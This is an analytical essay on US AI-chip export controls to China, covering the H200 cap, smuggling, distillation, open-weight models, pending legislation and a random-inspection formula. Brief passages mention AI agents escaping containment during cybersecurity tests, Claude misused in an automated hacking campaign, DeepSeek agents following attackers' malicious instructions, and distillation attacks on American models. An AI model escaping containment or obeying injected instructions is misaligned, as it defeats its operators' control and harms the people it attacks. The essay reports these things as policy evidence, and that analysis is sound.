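The 2 million figure is the weakest input, because Egan and Sanders inferred it from the date when H200 sales began. If the true number were 1.5 million, the cap would be about 640,000 H200s. The 85 percent figure is better supported, because Epoch AI put the US share of world AI compute in early 2025 at 74.4 percent and the share of all other countries except China at 11.5 percent, which gives the United States nearly 87 percent of the compute outside China.

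Egan and Sanders also assumed that the government would license only the two chips subject to the tariff. They estimate that China could import 2.3 million H200-equivalents if the government approved every chip the rule newly allows, including the H100.

### Comparing the cap with China's own production

Egan and Sanders estimated China's domestic AI chip production in 2026 by averaging two forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 300,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, with output limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of the newer 910D. Egan and Sanders converted both forecasts to H200-equivalents by processing power, which gave an average of 390,000.

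By that average, a 910C equals about three-quarters of an H200, so the two forecasts come to roughly 230,000 and 550,000 H200-equivalents. The cap of 890,000 is almost four times the lower forecast and 1.6 times the higher one. Egan and Sanders acknowledge that the forecasts are uncertain and that China could produce far more if it solved its memory problem.

They describe the cap as more than twice the computing power Chinese factories would produce in 2026. But the cap is a single running total, not a yearly allowance. It depends on American purchases of H200s, so it will hardly grow now that American buyers have mostly moved on to newer chips. At the 2026 rate, Chinese factories would match the whole cap in a little over two years.

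The allowance is still very large. Egan and Sanders calculate that it is about twice the capacity of the world's largest data centre and nearly as much as OpenAI had deployed worldwide in late 2025. They consider it enough to train models that match or surpass the best American ones. Splitting the chips among several companies would make that harder but not rule it out. If ten companies split them equally, each would have about 85,000 H200s, and several thousand advanced chips are enough to train a large model.

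### Why a fixed number of chips matters less over time

Egan and Sanders point out that America's lead would still widen if its compute kept tripling each year, close to its historical rate, while chip exports to China stayed fixed. Exported chips that equalled 9 percent of US compute when China received them would equal 3 percent a year later and 1 percent after two years. Egan and Sanders conclude that this growth would "mitigate but not eliminate" the harm to national security.

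This is a competition argument, since the exported chips can train the same models in two years regardless of how many chips the United States has by then. The argument also depends on the quantity of exported chips staying fixed, which Egan and Sanders doubt. They describe the rule as a statement of current policy, because the administration can change it or approve exports above the cap at any time. They expect American chipmakers to use the rule to seek permission to export better chips. If the government applied the same formula to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation after Hopper, China's allowance would grow with American purchases of current chips instead of staying nearly constant.

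### The safeguards in the rule

Exporters must certify that military-linked and blacklisted organisations will not use the chips. Egan and Sanders think this condition is almost impossible to enforce, because a buyer in China can easily pass chips to someone else. Researchers discovered in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used a company called Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. Checks on a chip's location could help catch such transfers but would not reveal who was using the chip over the internet.

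The rule requires exporters to find out how their customers screen remote users, so a cloud company such as Alibaba would have to report on its own clients. Egan and Sanders call this unrealistic because Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services.

Separating civilian buyers from military ones may not even help. Egan and Sanders cite CSET research which found that, among organisations that had won several AI contracts with the Chinese military, nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. This finding also supports the claim that better commercial models lead to military advantage, which Egan's 2025 report largely assumed. The American companies xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI likewise have Pentagon contracts, worth a total of $800 million.

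Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use manufacturing capacity that would otherwise serve the US market. The H200 needs the same TSMC production process and advanced packaging as the better Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had said that its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. High-bandwidth memory was also scarce. SK Hynix, which has about 60 percent of the market, had sold out through 2026, and its competitor Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its main customers' demand. With supply this short, making an H200 for China could mean that an American buyer goes without a better chip, which would add to China's computing power and reduce that of the United States. The rule does not cover reductions in supply to allied countries.

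Egan and Sanders call the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", but this criticism applies more to the conditions on users and supply than to the rest of the rule. The government can check a chip's specifications in the testing laboratory and count the chips that pass through, so it can enforce the cap for as long as it wants to.

### What became of the H200 sales

During 2026 Beijing restricted H200 sales more tightly than the American cap did. Egan and Sanders had noticed the first signs in January. Chinese customs authorities were reportedly telling agents that H200s could not enter the country, while officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". They thought this ambiguity could give Beijing leverage before a summit with Trump, protect demand for Huawei's chips, and let Beijing cut off imports of American chips once it no longer needed them.

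Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Even at $25,000 a chip, half of what smugglers' customers paid for an H100 in Malaysia, that would be fewer than 100,000 chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

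The estimate of 850,000 was therefore reasonable for what Nvidia might supply, but it poorly predicted what China would accept in the first year. The chips in Hong Kong still matter because Beijing could quickly add them to China's compute if it decided to accept them and Washington did not block them.

### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Supporters of selling American chips to China think the sales can protect the US lead. They expect that if Chinese developers build their work around Nvidia's products, they will keep buying them, and money that might have gone to Huawei will go to an American company. In Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Jensen Huang told the Senate hearing on 3 December that the country is "best served" when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He added that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of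 them than any other country.

Egan had replied to the dependence argument in CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, a commentary for Just Security from September 2025, when the administration was considering a version of Blackwell for China. She agrees that the argument has "some merit". Nvidia has spent nearly two decades developing CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its chips. Engineers who know CUDA and rely on its libraries have good reason to stay with Nvidia.

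Egan argues that this does not give the United States lasting control. She compares a chip to a generator, whose maker cannot control the electricity once the machine is running, while a utility company can raise its prices or cut off the supply. Chinese developers can run their own software on American chips and replace the chips gradually as domestic ones improve.

She also cites American companies that moved away from Nvidia. Anthropic trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips but moved most of its computing to other systems, including Amazon's Trainium chips. Google DeepMind now trains Gemini on Google's own processors. Egan reasons that if these companies could switch without political pressure, Chinese companies with their government's encouragement probably can too.

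The examples show that developers can overcome the software problem, but Anthropic and Google had access to many good alternative chips, while Chinese companies have fewer. Chinese companies may therefore depend on Nvidia less because of CUDA than because China's chip production is limited. If so, their dependence would end once Chinese factories caught up, regardless of how many chips Nvidia had sold them in the meantime.

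Egan seems to take dependence more seriously outside China. In their H200 analysis, she and Sanders warn that China could export AI infrastructure and leave other countries "locked-in on the Chinese tech stack". The two positions are compatible if the effect depends on the buyer. China has a large chip industry and a well-funded plan to replace foreign suppliers, while most countries that might buy Chinese systems have neither. In 2026, Beijing held back American chips even as Chinese companies wanted more compute, which supports her view of China.

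### Self-reliance and chipmaking equipment

Another objection, which Huang and others in the technology industry make, is that the controls push China to build its own chip industry faster, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds. A September 2024 commentary on CNAS's own site favours competition over control.

Egan accepts part of the objection, warning in her 2025 report that too much reliance on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage supply chains beyond US control. This is one reason she wants Washington to promote American technology abroad as well as protect it. But she does not think selling chips to China would meaningfully reduce its commitment to its own semiconductor industry, in which it was already investing close to $100 billion through a state fund.

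The stored H200s are good evidence that an offer of American chips does not end China's pursuit of self-reliance, but weaker evidence of how that pursuit began. Years of American restrictions gave Beijing a strong reason not to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. A licence that the administration can withdraw at any time does little to remove that reason.

Limits on chipmaking equipment are meant to make it harder for China to replace the chips it cannot buy. If the United States limits only chips, demand moves to Chinese manufacturers, who can buy foreign machines to meet it. A working production line then adds to China's compute every year, while a shipment of chips adds to it only once.

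*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production*, a CNAS commentary by Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Egan, responded to a Reuters report that China had apparently built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography system, the machine manufacturers use to make the most advanced chips. A prototype is a long way from large-scale production, but it suggests that China is working to replace chipmaking machines as well as chips. The self-reliance objection therefore applies to equipment controls too, although the machines are harder to replace than chips.

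### The AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts

By early December 2026 Congress was close to writing both kinds of limit into law, through the AI Overwatch Act for chips and the MATCH Act for the machines that make them. Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. That month Beijing objected to the plan to add three export control measures to the bill. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the plan as a new escalation in the US-China technology rivalry.

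Support for limiting China's access to Nvidia chips grew in November after reports about Huang's relationship with an executive of Megaspeed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a "developing consensus" in Congress on such limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to add the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and a third bill on tracking chips to the defence bill. The leaders expected to release the full bill within days. Congress had not yet passed it, but it has passed a defence bill every year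 for more than half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips at Blackwell's level to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips, so the H200 could still go to China if Congress didn't object. The ban would prevent the extension to Blackwell that Egan and Sanders warned about, but perhaps only temporarily. If US compute continued to triple each year, it would grow about fivefold in 18 months, so by the time the ban could end, a given number of Blackwells would be about a fifth as large relative to US compute.

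The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Their governments would have 150 days to align their own controls with US controls. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so limits on servicing can affect equipment that China already owns. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require US permission instead. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, which gives the Netherlands an economic reason to resist.

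Nvidia had lobbied successfully against a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, the year before. At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and asked how he could now support it.

### How far policy could move the compute gap

Goujon and Reynolds of Rhodium Group, which is separate from CNAS, estimate how these choices would affect the compute installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms. They compare the two amounts under two policies. Under the "transactional" policy, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large US cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, the US government restricts such rentals, acts against smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The results for 2030 depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

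| Policy | US compute relative to China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Goujon and Reynolds estimate that strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. Their scenario combines withdrawing the H200 licences with limits on rentals and smuggling, so they do not attribute the whole effect to the licences. Withdrawing the licences would probably contribute less than the other two changes, because shipments have already halted.

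The table also helps to test the self-reliance objection. If strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and a transactional policy keeps it slow, as the objection's supporters argue, the United States would have five times China's compute in 2030 under either policy. If the controls have less effect on Chinese production than that, strict enforcement leaves a larger gap. On these estimates, there is no reason to expect chip sales to produce a bigger American lead by 2030. The objection could still matter later, once China had a large chip industry of its own, and the ratios leave out the revenue that American companies would lose and any Chinese retaliation.

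The growth rates that CNAS authors use allow a rough conversion from America's advantage in compute to its lead in models. If US compute triples each year and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the effective compute of American developers grows about 8.5 times a year. A country with a sixth of America's compute would then be about 10 months behind, and one with a twelfth would be about 14 months behind. Each doubling of the compute ratio adds about four months. This assumes that both countries know the same methods and devote the same share of their compute to training. Distillation would shorten the lag, as it may have done for R1.

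Whether a four-month lead justifies the controls depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Goujon and Reynolds describe the main disagreement as whether fully automated AI research would give the first country to achieve it a decisive lead or would have more gradual effects. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has only a short time to use its advantage, so even a few months could be decisive. Some of them also want to use the lead to slow American development safely. Huang sees self-improvement as another step in the ordinary development of AI, in which case a few months' lead would matter much less.

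## How chip limits are meant to slow dangerous capabilities

Like the competition rationale, the safety rationale depends on the link between compute and capability. Some abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen or breaking into computer networks without human guidance, appear first in models that take thousands of chips to train. If few organisations can get that many chips, few can build such models, and the rest have to wait for more chips or a method that needs fewer. Governments and companies can use the delay to prepare, for example by repairing software before attackers have AI that can find its flaws. The argument doesn't hold for anyone who can get the ability without getting the chips.

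### How many smuggled chips are too many

Fist and Grunewald made a version of this argument in October 2023, in the first of their two papers on chip smuggling. To decide how much smuggling the United States could tolerate, they first considered what AI capabilities the chips could produce. They named two emerging ones: scientific research that someone could turn into biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks that an AI system carries out on its own. Their sources on the biological danger include Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

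A lab then needed thousands or tens of thousands of chips to develop a frontier general-purpose model. It could in theory use fewer or older chips, but that would cost more and take longer. The CNAS paper therefore set the ideal limit on smuggling at tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what a single lab needed. Its authors later estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, more than a hundred times that limit.

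Suppose that training a dangerous model takes three months on 10,000 chips. A lab limited to 500 chips would need five years to do the same calculations.

Fist and Grunewald give a competition reason in the same passage. They write that China needs enough chips for several labs to "keep pace with U.S. AI progress", and they count it as a benefit that stricter enforcement would make this more expensive. In 2023 a single limit could serve both aims because the models Fist and Grunewald feared were also the most advanced ones. Over time the two aims require different limits. Frontier labs use more chips each year, so a limit meant to stop China from matching them could rise. But a limit meant to keep a particular ability out of reach would have to fall as better methods reduce the compute that ability requires. Fist and Grunewald do not say which aim the limit should follow.

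Fist and Grunewald designed their proposed inspections to detect 10,000 or more smuggled chips in six months, about the number in a large training cluster. The inspections could not have enforced a limit of hundreds of chips.

### The reasons in the 2023 and 2025 papers

The 2023 paper covers two of the three dangers, hostile states and small groups. It seeks measures that could also keep chips from "rogue states and dangerous non-state actors", and gives Russia, terrorists and criminals as examples. Its argument does not involve accidents or loss of control, and it mentions catastrophic AI failures only in the standard description of the AI Safety and Stability Project at the end.

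In the 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist name only hostile states as threats. They say the controls are intended to target state-backed military and intelligence projects in China, and they mention Russia and Iran as other adversaries. They no longer give biological weapons, chemical weapons or autonomous cyberattacks as reasons for the controls. Their conclusion calls for action to "protect America's compute advantage", which is a competition reason. Catastrophic failures again appear only in the project description.

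Some of the language still suggests a concern with dangerous technology. Grunewald and Fist compare chips with highly enriched uranium, another dual-use good, and want intelligence agencies to apply their nonproliferation experience. But they do not say which AI capabilities they want to keep from spreading or how many chips would be tolerable.

This is weak evidence that the two authors had stopped worrying about the dangers they named in 2023. The later paper is mostly about enforcement, and it addresses officials and companies that already had a rule to enforce. This does show that the two authors thought they could argue for enforcement without citing those dangers.

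The 2025 paper also has evidence linking chips to capability. Only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips. For training, the best banned chip was about seven times as fast as the best chip China could legally import, and two to three times as fast as the best Chinese chip.

### The argument that the controls are "too leaky"

About two weeks before the first smuggling paper, CNAS posted the opening of a Foreign Policy commentary, *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), which called chip controls "too leaky to be a reliable method" for slowing the spread of high-risk AI systems. People who cannot buy AI chips could smuggle them or legally rent computing power from a cloud company. They could also steal a finished model, or download an open one and adapt it for misuse.

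Governments can respond to chip smuggling and rented compute with better enforcement or wider rules, but chip rules cannot stop people from using trained models that have been stolen or openly released. The commentary also warned that broad restrictions could damage American firms' dominance of the chip market and so weaken "a key lever for AI governance". On this view, American market power serves safety because Washington can control chips only while the world depends on American suppliers.

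Three years later the same problems remained. According to a Just Security commentary (2026) that CNAS also posted, Chinese developers were building their models with smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation.

### Theft and open-weight models

A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies them gets the result of months of computation at once. Daniel Remler, a CNAS senior fellow who previously worked on AI policy at the State Department, and his colleague Ben Hayum list industrial espionage among China's ways around its shortage of compute. Their CNAS paper *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their models with cybersecurity and checks on insiders. Chip limits cannot replace these defences, and they may make theft more attractive, because a finished model is worth more to a developer who lacks the chips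 to train one.

Attackers don't need to steal open-weight models, because the weights are public. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that users, including would-be attackers, need only the computing power to run them.

Running a model takes little computing power compared with training it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the consultancy AKE Group's *China* (2026), independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks. If a user compresses each parameter to four bits, the model takes 1.4 terabytes. Ten H200s have enough memory to hold it, and two standard servers of eight chips each would leave room for the working data. In most countries a criminal group could buy or rent that many chips without breaking the export rules.

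American chip limits may also have encouraged open releases. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, says Beijing supports open weights partly as a hedge against US bans on computing exports. It also reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of a model as capable as K3.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a CNAS commentary by Vivek Chilukuri, discusses draft Chinese export controls that suggest Beijing may be moving away from open-weight models. If China stopped publishing its best models, that could do more to keep them from criminals than cutting its chip supply further.

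### Distillation

Distillation gives a developer some of a stronger model's abilities without access to its parameters. In Senate testimony, Helen Toner (2026) of Georgetown's CSET cited a report by Anthropic on three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic believed that they had tried to distil its models through more than 16 million exchanges, spread across upwards of 24,000 accounts.

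Remler and Hayum describe four ways a developer can use a stronger model's answers: to write training examples, to reveal the steps of the model's reasoning, to remove errors from existing data, and to grade another model's attempts at hard problems. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, identifies step-by-step reasoning as the most valuable ability to gain this way, because it is the most expensive to build.

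By one estimate, the interactions that Anthropic reported total 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. Remler and Hayum compare this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on worked examples. They write that the extracted total would be larger by "orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. An equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, so "orders of magnitude" is too strong.

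Although American chips produce the answers used in distillation, Remler and Hayum still want to maintain and strengthen chip controls, which limit the compute Chinese developers have to train on those answers and deploy the resulting models. *AI Distillation Attacks*, published by IAPS, where Grunewald works, makes a similar point, citing Anthropic's view that distillation at scale still takes substantial compute.

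How much compute it takes depends on the step. A common rule of thumb is that training requires six calculations per parameter for each token. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time, learning from all 400 billion tokens would take:

6 × 40 billion × 400 billion ≈ 10²³ calculations

A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could do this in about three days, so chip limits will not prevent it. Building the base model takes far more compute, because developers train it on trillions of tokens. Practice on hard problems can also take a lot of compute, because the Chinese developer's own chips have to produce the attempts, even if an American model grades them. Chip limits therefore hinder a newcomer more than a company that already has a strong base model, as several Chinese companies do.

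Nobody has measured how much distillation has helped Chinese developers overall. Remler and Hayum explain that a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation could explain why Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles, but so could a choice by Chinese companies to put their limited resources into the most useful skills.

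Distillation also poses a safety risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distillation can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. Even if the copy is weaker than the original, it may be more useful to a criminal because it refuses fewer requests.

### Better methods and smaller models

Efficiency gains also shorten the delay that a chip limit can cause. Egan cites an estimate that the necessary compute halves every eight months. At that rate, the lab with 500 chips could have its dangerous model in less than three years instead of five. It could wait two years, until training took an eighth as much compute, and then finish in seven and a half months.

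The same estimate roughly indicates how long a chip limit can delay a particular ability. A developer with a tenth of the necessary compute would catch up in about 27 months through better methods alone. If its compute also tripled each year, catching up would take about 13 months. Even a permanent limit on chips therefore only delays the ability.

Developers can also shrink a model after training it. Remler (2026) reports in *Red Lines* that Alibaba's Qwen3 family includes 32 models, the smallest of which can run on a phone. A small model can keep much of a large one's ability at a narrow task. If that task is dangerous, controls on data-centre chips offer no protection, because the user does not need such chips.

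Remler thinks the export controls give Chinese developers a reason to design models that need less compute. This is bad for safety, since a more efficient model is easier for everyone to run. It is unclear how far ahead Chinese developers are in efficiency. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that one American model cost 35 percent less to run than a DeepSeek model of similar ability.

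### *Red Lines* and absolute risk

*Red Lines* is the CNAS report that comes closest to judging China's AI by a safety standard. Remler asks policymakers to measure what Chinese systems can do and pay less attention to how far they trail American ones. He argues that describing AI development as a race can mislead officials. A growing American lead can make them complacent while Chinese systems become more dangerous, and a shrinking lead can look like defeat even if those systems have gained no important new ability.

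He sorts the risks by the kind of power involved and by whether they come from the Chinese state's own use of AI or from its spread abroad.

| Kind of power | Use by the Chinese state | Spread of Chinese AI abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic (physical force) | Better weapons, military planning and cyber operations | Hostile states and armed groups use open models for military, cyber or biological purposes |
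| Cognitive (belief and perception) | Surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Foreign users expose their data and absorb the party's views |
| Economic and technological | Industrial self-sufficiency and dominance | Other countries come to depend on Chinese systems |

Deliberate use by a hostile state and misuse by small groups fit into this table, but loss of control does not. Remler leaves "uncontrolled autonomous behavior" to other researchers, except where the weak safeguards of Chinese models make it worse.

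Remler examines seven leading developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. (His executive summary lists Baidu in place of ByteDance.) His findings on cyberattacks are the most worrying. On CyBench, a set of professional hacking exercises, several Chinese models could handle simple security tests but needed human guidance for multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete some harder tasks alone. Remler expected that Chinese models could reach that level during 2026.

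He presents the CyBench scores in two charts. One shows a widening gap between the best American and Chinese results. The other marks the scores at which a model can manage basic break-ins, longer chains of attack and complex operations on its own, and shows Chinese models moving up through these levels. The widening gap could reassure someone concerned only with competition, but the Chinese models' growing ability to carry out attacks would still worry anyone defending a hospital's network.

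Remler's forecast was probably right. His chart runs to April, and the last American record on it belongs to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By July, evaluators ranked Kimi K3 above the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on composite benchmarks. These general benchmarks do not measure hacking directly, but it would be surprising if K3's hacking ability were still below the level GPT-5 reached in 2025.

DeepSeek's R1 also had weaker safeguards, refusing harmful cyber requests less than half as often as two American models. When a likely Chinese group used Anthropic's Claude for an almost fully automated hacking campaign, Anthropic could detect it, but nobody can monitor or cut off a model that attackers run on their own machines.

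The biological evidence is less certain. R1 scored 38.6 percent on the text questions of a practical virology test, where human experts averaged 22.6 percent. Making a weapon takes far more than a good score on such a test, and the most rigorous studies of that risk have left out Chinese models. Remler himself says it remains unclear how these abilities translate into misuse.

He also found that safeguards weakened in some versions and recovered in later ones. When Tencent moved to reasoning models, the share of harmful biology questions that its systems refused fell from 98 to 6 percent, and ByteDance's fell from 96 to 7 percent. Refusals recovered after public benchmarks exposed the problem, and some models from late 2025 refuse most such questions. This contradicts Remler's later statement that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risks. But refusals give limited protection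 in an open-weight model, because users can remove them with further training.

Many of his other findings have little to do with compute, since a developer with fewer chips can still build an insecure or biased model. CAISI found that DeepSeek's agents, which carry out tasks for a user, were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions from attackers. An updated version of R1 repeated Communist Party talking points in 25.7 percent of its Chinese answers, up from 9.3 percent.

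### What *Red Lines* concludes about chips

Remler concludes that chip controls have worked as intended by limiting Chinese firms' ability to train models and run them across the economy. As evidence, he quotes Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie, who said in early 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. Remler also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, where Fist works, that American compute would be more than ten times China's if the United States exported no advanced chips.

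Chinese models have nevertheless stayed only about 3 to 12 months behind the best American models over the past two years. Remler attributes this to distillation. Smuggling, rented compute and chips that China bought legally must also have helped, and his evidence does not separate their effects.

He thinks the threats justify tighter export controls, but such controls are not among his six recommendations. Those cover rapid testing of Chinese models, security warnings, guidelines for cloud companies, classified tests, cooperation with allies and regular reports on China's AI industry. He argues that the government needs this information before it can set export controls well.

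With his method, officials could judge such controls by asking, for example, whether a measure would help keep Chinese AI from sustaining certain kinds of autonomous cyberattack by 2028. This is a more useful test for safety than the size of the American lead. To apply it to chips, officials would also need to know how much compute that capability requires and how quickly the amount is falling. *Red Lines* estimates neither, so it provides no basis for a better limit than the 2023 paper's tens or hundreds of chips.

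The method also applies only to China. Remler argues that researchers have concentrated on American models and exaggerated the threat they pose. His complaint about the lack of testing is reasonable, since attackers can use Chinese models too. But under the safety rationale, a dangerous open-weight model is equally bad whichever country it comes from, and Remler accepts that users can also strip the safeguards from American ones.

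### Which dangers chip limits can delay

Chip limits are most useful against a hostile state that wants to use AI on a large scale. Monitoring a population, running thousands of hacking agents or supporting a whole army takes compute every day, even if the state stole or distilled the model. Chip limits are less useful against a single important project, because a government with hundreds of thousands of chips can give a weapons laboratory the few thousand it needs and leave commercial companies with the shortage.

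The limits can delay a Chinese company's first publication of a model dangerous enough to help criminals and terrorists. That delay is worth having, but it could be short, and a developer elsewhere might publish such a model first. Once one is published, anyone can keep a copy, and further limits on China's chips would not take the capability away. According to another commentary in Just Security, export controls "may buy time" but are unlikely to succeed once open-weight releases have spread innovation around the world. That commentary is about who leads in AI, but the point applies even more strongly to misuse, because a terrorist group does not need the best model.

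Accidents and loss of control are the risks that chip limits on China reduce least. The limits may slow Chinese developers, whose weaker safeguards could make accidents more likely. But the most advanced systems are American. Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, a separate CNAS publication from 2026, opens by citing disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that their AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. Neither smuggling paper proposes to limit those companies' chips.

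## Tools against smuggling and which aim they serve

In 2023 and 2025 Fist and Grunewald proposed ways to catch smuggled chips, from random inspections to rewards for informants. Export controls need such tools whether the aim is safety or competition, but the aim affects how much smuggling the tools have to catch. Losing a thousand chips to smugglers hardly changes the American lead, but the same chips in one data centre could matter a good deal for safety. Anyone worried about criminals or terrorists also needs tools that work outside China.

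### A chip registry and random inspections

Fist and Grunewald thought in 2023 that BIS's main difficulty was not knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. In that year's CNAS paper they proposed a central registry of chips and their owners. Owners would have to tell BIS when they resold, destroyed or lost a chip.

A registry only records what owners report, so every two weeks BIS would also inspect a random sample of chips. It would order the owners to mail them to one of about 30 US government trade offices around the world. The deadline would be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China or Russia unnoticed. Staff would check the chip's identity, look for signs of tampering and confirm where the parcel came from, then return the chip within a day or two. If the owner could not produce the chip, BIS could investigate the chip's present and past owners or temporarily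 stop the owner from buying more. The extra work for data centres would be small, because they already replace failing chips an estimated 10 to 100 times as often as they would have to remove chips for inspection.

BIS would not have to find every smuggled chip. A large training cluster needs thousands of them, so a modest random sample would probably include at least one. The CNAS paper gives this formula for the size of the sample:

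inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Here S is the number of controlled chips abroad, N is the smallest number of smuggled chips that BIS wants to detect, and ln is the natural logarithm. The required confidence, p, is the chance that the sample includes at least one smuggled chip if N have been smuggled.

If N of the S chips are missing, a randomly chosen chip is accounted for with probability 1 − N/S, and n randomly chosen chips are all accounted for with probability (1 − N/S)ⁿ. BIS wants this chance of finding no missing chips to be at most 1 − p, and solving for n gives the formula.

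Fist and Grunewald worked it through for one million chips abroad, 10,000 smuggled chips and 90 percent confidence:

ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) ≈ 229 inspections

To have the same confidence about every six-month period, BIS would need about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. Fist and Grunewald estimated that the inspection system would cost about $11 million a year, mostly for staff. It could handle 30,000 inspections a year, but at $200 each, that many would raise the total to about $17 million.

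### How the number of inspections depends on the aim

The formula also applies to cases that Fist and Grunewald did not work through, such as one in which ten million controlled chips are abroad and BIS still wants 90 percent confidence.

| Missing chips to detect | Inspections needed |
|---|---|
| 140,000 | about 164 |
| 10,000 | about 2,300 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 |
| 100 | about 230,000 |

The top row is close to the CNAS estimate of smuggling in 2024. An official could learn from 164 inspections whether smuggling is eroding the American lead, but would need 140 times as many if the concern is what one group could do with 1,000 chips.

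The difference between the number of inspections each aim requires grows with the world's stock of chips. For small losses, the number needed for 90 percent confidence is about 2.3 divided by the share of chips that are missing. The competition rationale also concerns shares, so if an official would tolerate losing 1 percent of exported chips, about 230 inspections are enough whether one million or a hundred million chips are abroad. A safety limit is a fixed number of chips, at least until better methods lower it, so each doubling of the stock doubles the inspections needed.

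All these figures assume that the registry is complete, sampling is random and no smuggled chip passes inspection. BIS cannot select for inspection any smuggled chips that never entered the registry. If half of the smuggled chips pass inspection, perhaps because their owners can get them back in time, BIS needs twice as many inspections.

Fist and Grunewald would depart from random sampling by inspecting risky buyers more often and trusted firms less often. That makes the program more efficient as long as BIS knows whom to trust. Megaspeed, which Nvidia had certified as a cloud provider, might have counted as a trusted firm. Fist and Grunewald would also exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips while such purchases remained a small part of the market, but this exemption would give smugglers a reason to split their orders.

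### Checks by sellers and reports of transfers

By 2025, Grunewald and Fist no longer recommended random inspections. They thought manual checks were inadequate because smugglers could fool inspectors and could combine many small orders into a large cluster once the chips were in China. Their six new recommendations rely more on companies, software and informants.

Grunewald and Fist want Nvidia and its distributors to examine buyers more closely and to demand the same from every firm they sell to. The Semiconductor Industry Association says some chip companies, which it does not name, already verify customers' addresses, forbid resale in their contracts and audit distributors' sales data. Such checks can expose a buyer with no plausible use for the chips, or a data centre that has fewer chips than it bought. The sellers would pay for the checks, and Grunewald and Fist think they can afford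 to, since Nvidia's net income was $30 billion in its 2024 fiscal year.

These checks are limited because they are voluntary and because most smuggling probably happens after a distributor has sold the chips. A seller can also accept weak answers, as Nvidia apparently did from Megaspeed. Grunewald and Fist would have companies give BIS their plans in confidence so that officials could verify compliance with them. In 2023 the two had gone further and suggested a licence for large exports, which could have required sellers to visit the buyer's site.

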